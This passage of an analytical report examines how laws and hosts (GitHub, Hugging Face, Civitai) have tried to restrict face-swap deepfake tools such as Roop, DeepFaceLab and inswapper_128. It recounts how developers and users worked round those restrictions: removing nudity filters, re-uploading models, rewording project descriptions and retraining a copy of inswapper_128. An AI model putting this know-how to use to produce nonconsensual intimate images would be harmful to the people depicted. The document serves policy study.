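Since 19 May 2026, TAKE IT DOWN has required websites that host the images to give people a way to report an intimate image and to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, enforces this. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites as the duty began, according to Newsroom America (2026). The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, directs people to a government site where they can complain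 about a platform that misses the deadline. British law instead requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will come across illegal material. The regulator, Ofcom, has sent formal demands for information to 4chan and to one of the two unnamed sites in the study by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro.

Removal on request still requires the person pictured to find and report each copy. Ding and Suresh object to this burden and argue that new images will keep appearing unless governments also deal with the technology that creates them.

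### Whether the laws reach toolmakers

Open face-swap programs played little part in prompting most of these laws. The DEFIANCE bill first appeared in January 2024, days after sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X. Journalists traced those images to a Telegram group whose members reportedly used Microsoft Designer, a commercial image generator. Senator Ted Cruz promoted TAKE IT DOWN with the case of a Texas schoolgirl whose classmate had used AI to turn clothed photographs of her into nudes. More recently, the pressure came after people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make millions of sexualised images of women and girls, according to WIRED. Legislators were responding to the harm the images did to people, and the offences they wrote cover face swaps even though they were not designed for them.

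The same approach places few obligations on the software's developers. TAKE IT DOWN applies to the people who publish images and the platforms that host them, and Medeiros and colleagues note that it exempts tool developers, teachers and people who request images. s0md3v wrote that the Stable Diffusion extension might add watermarks or shut down if the law required it. No such law existed at the time, and TAKE IT DOWN requires neither measure.

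Some governments have since targeted the tools themselves. Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), a critic of both xAI and nudification apps, thinks the company has a good case because the law is far too broad. WIRED reported that same month that Britain and the EU planned to ban nudification apps by the end of 2026. Medeiros and colleagues give December 2027 as the earliest date for the EU ban, but the news report they cite covers a package that also delayed other AI rules, so that date may apply to those rules instead.

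Whether a ban on nudification tools covered a program like Roop would depend on how the law defined them. Roop does not generate a nude body, and its author could point to its nudity filter to argue that it was meant for something else. A developer who removed the filter and advertised the result as uncensored would have a harder time making that argument. The distinction is not always clear in commercial products. A researcher at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told WIRED that some apps that look like harmless face swappers also undress people. A definition that included every program that can put a face on a naked body would cover Roop, but also the software that film studios use for stunt doubles.

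## What happened when code and weights were restricted

Sites that hosted face-swap software had to decide what to allow while legislators were still working out how to define a nudification tool. GitHub hosted most of the code, including Roop, which s0md3v had left online after closing the project. The weights of inswapper_128, the learned numbers that make the model work, are in a separate file, and copies of it spread through other hosts.

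### GitHub's rule on deepfake tools

According to the Daily Dot, GitHub took down copies of DeepNude in 2019 under a rule against obscene sexual content. The program generated nude images of women from clothed photographs. But the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a US campaign group, found DeepNude's original code on GitHub in February 2024. In a letter to GitHub's chief executive on 3 April, NCOSE (2024) counted 68 nudification repositories, up from 54 nine months earlier, and complained that its reports of such projects had received only automated replies.

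GitHub proposed a rule specific to deepfakes on 18 April. It covered any project intended for making nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) or disinformation with synthetic media, and any project that promoted or hinted at such a use. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* cited the year's elections and several high-profile cases of sexual deepfakes. The company modeled the rule on its malware policy, which lets researchers share attack code for study but bans hosting projects that are actively doing harm. The rule took effect after the public comment period ended on 20 May.

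Many commenters objected to GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*. One asked about Stable Diffusion, a general image generator that people often adapt to a real person's likeness. Banning it would make the rule far too broad, but allowing it would exempt a very common deepfake tool. Others pointed out that a developer could market a tool as something else, and that GitHub had refused to remove programs for cheating in online games. One thought that the rule should target the finished images, and that governments were better placed to write it.

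GitHub's staff replied that Stable Diffusion and general-purpose programs built around it could stay. Moderators would look at a project's context and how its developers described its intended use. Researchers could still share methods for removing a model's restrictions, and anyone who lost a project could appeal. The staff wanted the rule to limit access to "tools configured for harm to a mass audience" and did not expect it to end deepfakes. They told the person who had asked about game cheats only that they were making no other policy changes.

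GitHub's rule addressed the concern about Stable Diffusion better than the concern about vagueness. The rule can treat two programs with identical code differently if one developer advertises film effects and the other advertises pornography. GitHub had little choice but to consider how developers present their projects, because a face swapper's code doesn't reveal its developer's intent. But a developer can sometimes comply by rewriting the description.

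GitHub's enforcement changed at least one program. ReActor, an extension that adds face swapping with inswapper_128 to Stable Diffusion, was still on GitHub in June 2024, weeks after the rule took effect, and its developer was advertising it as "uncensored". The documentation for a later version, preserved in ComfyDeploy's *How comfyui-reactor-node works in ComfyUI*, describes the original as "blocked" and lists a new nudity detector, added "to not violate GitHub rules". The same update added support for ReSwapper, which began on 28 October 2024, so the detector was probably added at least five months after the rule took effect. Anyone can still remove the detector from a copy, as people had done with Roop's filter.

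### DeepFaceLab's removal and return

The best-known dispute over the rule was about a link from DeepFaceLab's GitHub page to MrDeepFakes, the main site for sexual deepfakes. The page sent users there for technical help. In 2022 VICE pointed out that a popular deepfake of Tom Cruise was two clicks away from MrDeepFakes, because the artist's video linked to the GitHub page. According to NCOSE's letter, GitHub was still among the ten sites that referred the most visitors to MrDeepFakes in February 2024.

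During the comment period, DeepFaceLab's developer iperov wrote that GitHub would remove the repository in three days, although it had no working links to intimate content. He warned that removals would drive deepfake researchers underground and leave nothing for training detectors. He also wrote that he had been working on a new face-replacement method for several years and would now give it only to "VIP customers" instead of publishing it.

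GitHub's staff replied that they did not want to remove research, had contacted him in order to cooperate and could give him more time. They asked for a few changes, mainly that projects stop linking to sites that promote and distribute NCII. When GitHub's support team told iperov to remove the MrDeepFakes links, he objected that they led only to the forum. This was a weak defence, because members of that forum were teaching one another to make sexual deepfakes and selling them on commission. His other complaint, that nothing would stop GitHub from tightening the rule a year later, was stronger.

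Researchers already had DeepFaceLab's code and many other published methods, so the claim that detector research would run out of material was exaggerated. But a new method is harder to prepare for when its developer keeps it private, as iperov said he would.

The records of what happened next seem to contradict each other. A banner on GitHub shows that iperov archived the repository on 9 November 2023, five months before GitHub proposed the rule. Ecosyste.ms still listed it on 12 July 2024, with 46,283 stars and 10,383 forks. That autumn, NCOSE's *VICTORY! Microsoft's GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* and *An Ecosystem of Exploitation* (updated on 11 October) both reported that GitHub had removed it. Yet the project page for Petrov and colleagues' software has a banner with a second archiving date, 13 November 2024, and the code was still readable there in October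 2025.

In January 2025, WIRED described a deepfake program with 46,300 stars that GitHub had disabled in August 2024 and that had returned in November as an archive. WIRED did not name the program, but the star count and dates fit DeepFaceLab. NCOSE's announcement of the removal was therefore probably correct at the time but out of date a few weeks later. The restored page has no link to MrDeepFakes, which suggests that GitHub restored the project after iperov removed the links.

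GitHub got the change it had asked for, and the software stayed available. While the page was down, people could use the forks, and iperov distributed the ready-to-run Windows version through file-sharing services outside GitHub. WIRED found more than a dozen projects linked to sexual deepfakes still on GitHub, including copies of code GitHub had taken down. Removing the link may have kept some newcomers away from the guides and sellers on MrDeepFakes, but nobody measured this, and the site closed six months later.

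Newer face swappers have done well under the exemption for general-purpose tools. In January 2026, Ecosyste.ms still listed Deep-Live-Cam and FaceFusion among the most popular deepfake projects on GitHub.

### Withdrawing inswapper_128

Hugging Face, which hosts models and code, had disabled an unofficial copy of inswapper_128 by May 2024. In *Access to this model has been disabled*, the company explained that the model's author had requested this and that the original release did not specify a licence for redistribution. Neither reason concerned sexual imagery or fraud. A licence complaint is easier for a host to act on because the host doesn't have to work out how people use the file. RunDiffusion, a commercial service for running image models, also stopped supplying inswapper_128 because of licensing, but told customers how to add it themselves.

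InsightFace has not released the weights of its better models. FaceFusion's developers attribute this to ethics, but there was also a commercial motive. By August 2024 InsightFace had stopped maintaining inswapper_128 and was telling users who wanted higher resolution to switch to Picsi.Ai, its own face-swap product. It offers its newer models, Dax and Evi, "exclusively through commercial API authorization", so customers pay to send requests to a model they cannot download.

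Keeping the weights private gives InsightFace control it never had over inswapper_128. According to InsightFace's *Trust, Privacy & Responsible Face AI*, the company reviews each customer's intended use and can withdraw access later. It prohibits nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), impersonation without consent and attempts to defeat identity checks. A developer cannot enforce such terms on a file people already have, or easily charge for one that anyone can copy. Ethical and commercial motives both favor keeping the weights private, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more. The evidence for the commercial motive is more direct, because InsightFace itself sent users to its product, while the ethical explanation comes second-hand from FaceFusion.

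The old model stayed in circulation. In late 2024 Protect AI, a company that scans model files for security threats, listed a new upload to Hugging Face that included a compressed version of inswapper_128. ReActor's documentation gives the file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents, so that users can check that a copy from an unfamiliar site is genuine. In October 2026, almost four years after the release, Shchekotov and colleagues could still run the model as a baseline to compare with their own.

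Other developers could also train new models to imitate inswapper_128's outputs. RepositoryStats' *somanchiu / ReSwapper* dates one such project, ReSwapper, to 28 October 2024. Its developer ran pairs of faces through inswapper_128 and trained a new network to produce the same pictures. This gave the network correct images to learn from, which face-swap training usually lacks, and one consumer graphics card was enough for the training. The documentation for *ReSwapper* compares the new network with inswapper_128 after 429,500 and 1,019,500 training steps. ReActor's developer welcomed ReSwapper as an alternative but wrote that inswapper_128 still gave the best likeness.

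ReSwapper came with its training code and an open-source licence, which would make it harder to bring a licence complaint like the one Hugging Face accepted. It had only 141 stars after four months, perhaps because the better original was still easy to find.

### Marginal risk and the missing case

Whether developers should publish model weights was a major policy question in 2024. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that misuse of an open-weight model is not enough to justify restricting it. The paper focuses on the marginal risk of foundation models, which are large, general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. To assess it, an analyst has to establish how serious the threat was beforehand, which defences existed, what evidence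 there is of added harm and how easily the defences could adapt. The paper reviews seven kinds of misuse, including nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) and scams, and finds that earlier studies had mostly not assessed marginal risk in this way.

The paper does not claim that open release is harmless. A developer can ask hosts to stop distributing a file but cannot recall existing copies or see what people do with them, and the history of inswapper_128 shows both limits. The paper's 25 authors, who wrote in a personal capacity, include one person from GitHub and one from Hugging Face, both of which had an interest in the question.

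Kapoor and colleagues mention face swapping in an appendix, as a technology that existed before the models they discuss. They treat it as part of their baseline and do not assess the marginal risk of releasing face-swap tools. Their method can still be applied to inswapper_128, whose marginal risk depends on the victim. Someone who wanted to make a sexual deepfake of a film star in 2022 could already use DeepFaceLab, so the new model mainly saved time. The added risk was much greater for a classmate with a handful of photographs online, because DeepFaceLab was nearly useless with so few images. SimSwap had offered one-photo swaps since 2020, but without a simple program like Roop around it. MrDeepFakes members were writing guides to Roop within six months of its release, so they evidently found that it offered something earlier tools did not. Nobody has counted how many more people became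 victims as a result.

Another problem is that the baseline rises with every release. Once inswapper_128 was freely available, the developer of a slightly better face swapper could argue that publishing it would add little harm. Each developer in turn could be right, even as the tools became far better over many releases. Kapoor and colleagues expect marginal risk to change as models and defences improve, but assessing one release at a time can miss the accumulated effect.

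The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the marginal-risk approach in its July 2024 report and recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them for the time being (NTIA 2024). *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* acknowledges that open models have made NCII easier to create, and that companies with closed models can block requests for it more easily. It also notes that the fake images of Taylor Swift came from a closed model. Its discussion of sexual imagery covers image generators and nudifying apps, not face-swap programs.

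NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* covered models with at least 10 billion parameters, so face swappers fell outside its formal scope. Inswapper_128 has 138.3 million parameters, about one seventy-second of that threshold. The report acknowledges that size may be a poor guide to performance, particularly for image and video models. Size is an even poorer guide to misuse when a small model does one harmful thing well.

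GitHub also responded to the government's consultation on open weights. Its staff recommended that response to people who objected to the deepfake rule, but described it as background "not specific to this proposal". The open-weight debate of 2024 therefore made little use of a case in which people were already misusing weights that had been public for well over a year.

### The case for acting at hosts

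A host cannot recall copies either, but it can make a file harder to find, and people tend to look in a few well-known places. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable models of real people, most of them hosted on one site, Civitai. The models averaged about 430 downloads each. A policy change at Civitai could therefore affect most of the known supply.

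In April 2025, Civitai banned all content based on the likeness of a real person, living or dead, whatever the context. This ban is easier to enforce than GitHub's rule because a moderator only needs to know whether a model depicts a real person, not what its maker intended. It also covers satire and models of people who agreed to be depicted.

Some users had saved the models. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 re-uploaded to Hugging Face, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). Even if all of these were among the 35,000, they would make up only about one in seven. The rest may still be in use on smaller sites or in private collections, but the ban does seem to have made many of the models harder to find.

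Ding and colleagues drew on more than a hundred sources to map the technologies behind AI-generated NCII, which they sorted into 11 categories, from training datasets to payment processors. They placed GitHub, Hugging Face and Civitai among the supporting infrastructure. They mainly argue that removing one model or app achieves little when others are ready to replace it, so researchers should study how a restriction in one place affects the rest. They propose testing this by comparing Civitai's ban with the policies at GitHub and Hugging Face. One obstacle is that nudification app operators do not disclose which models they use, so a host cannot tell how many apps depend on a file it carries.

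A host has more control when people run a model on its site instead of downloading it. The nine image-editing tools that AI Forensics tested all ran on Hugging Face's pages. Paul Bouchaud, a lead researcher on that study, told WIRED that Hugging Face could easily filter the requests and the results, but left safeguards to each developer, and most added none. GitHub can't filter Roop's requests or results in this way because Roop runs on the user's computer.

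Hugging Face's policies forbid sexual deepfakes made without explicit consent, but a researcher at the American Sunlight Project told WIRED in 2026 that dozens of models naming real people were still on the site. The company had acted on inswapper_128 after the model's author identified the file and asked it to. People whose likenesses are in the other models may not know the files exist, so a host that waits for complaints will miss many of these models.

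### A gated release

ALADDIN, a face swapper that Shchekotov and colleagues presented in October 2026, shows how a developer can restrict weights before copies circulate. It works at 512 by 512 pixels, and the researchers acknowledge that a fast, realistic model makes it easier to mass-produce nonconsensual intimate images and deceptive images. They published the code but provide the weights only to researchers who apply and accept terms against impersonation, fraud and nonconsensual content. They also released a public detector, but it recognises only images made with ALADDIN.

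The researchers' reason for releasing anything is close to iperov's argument about detectors. One of them works at Sumsub, an identity-verification company that supported the project, and such companies need realistic swaps to test their defences. The researchers argue that because convincing tools are already public, defenders need examples at least as good as those available to attackers. This is a reasonable case for giving the model to people who build detectors, which gated access can do without giving it to everyone.

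Limiting the weights to approved users can fail in two ways. An approved user can pass the file on, and Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 1 language model, released to approved researchers in 2023, as proof that such limits are hard to enforce. A skilled team with the right data could also probably use the published code to train its own version, since the main stage of ALADDIN's training took about four and a half hours on four data-centre graphics cards. Training a model is still far more work than choosing a photograph and clicking Start, and many of the people who used Roop could not have done it.
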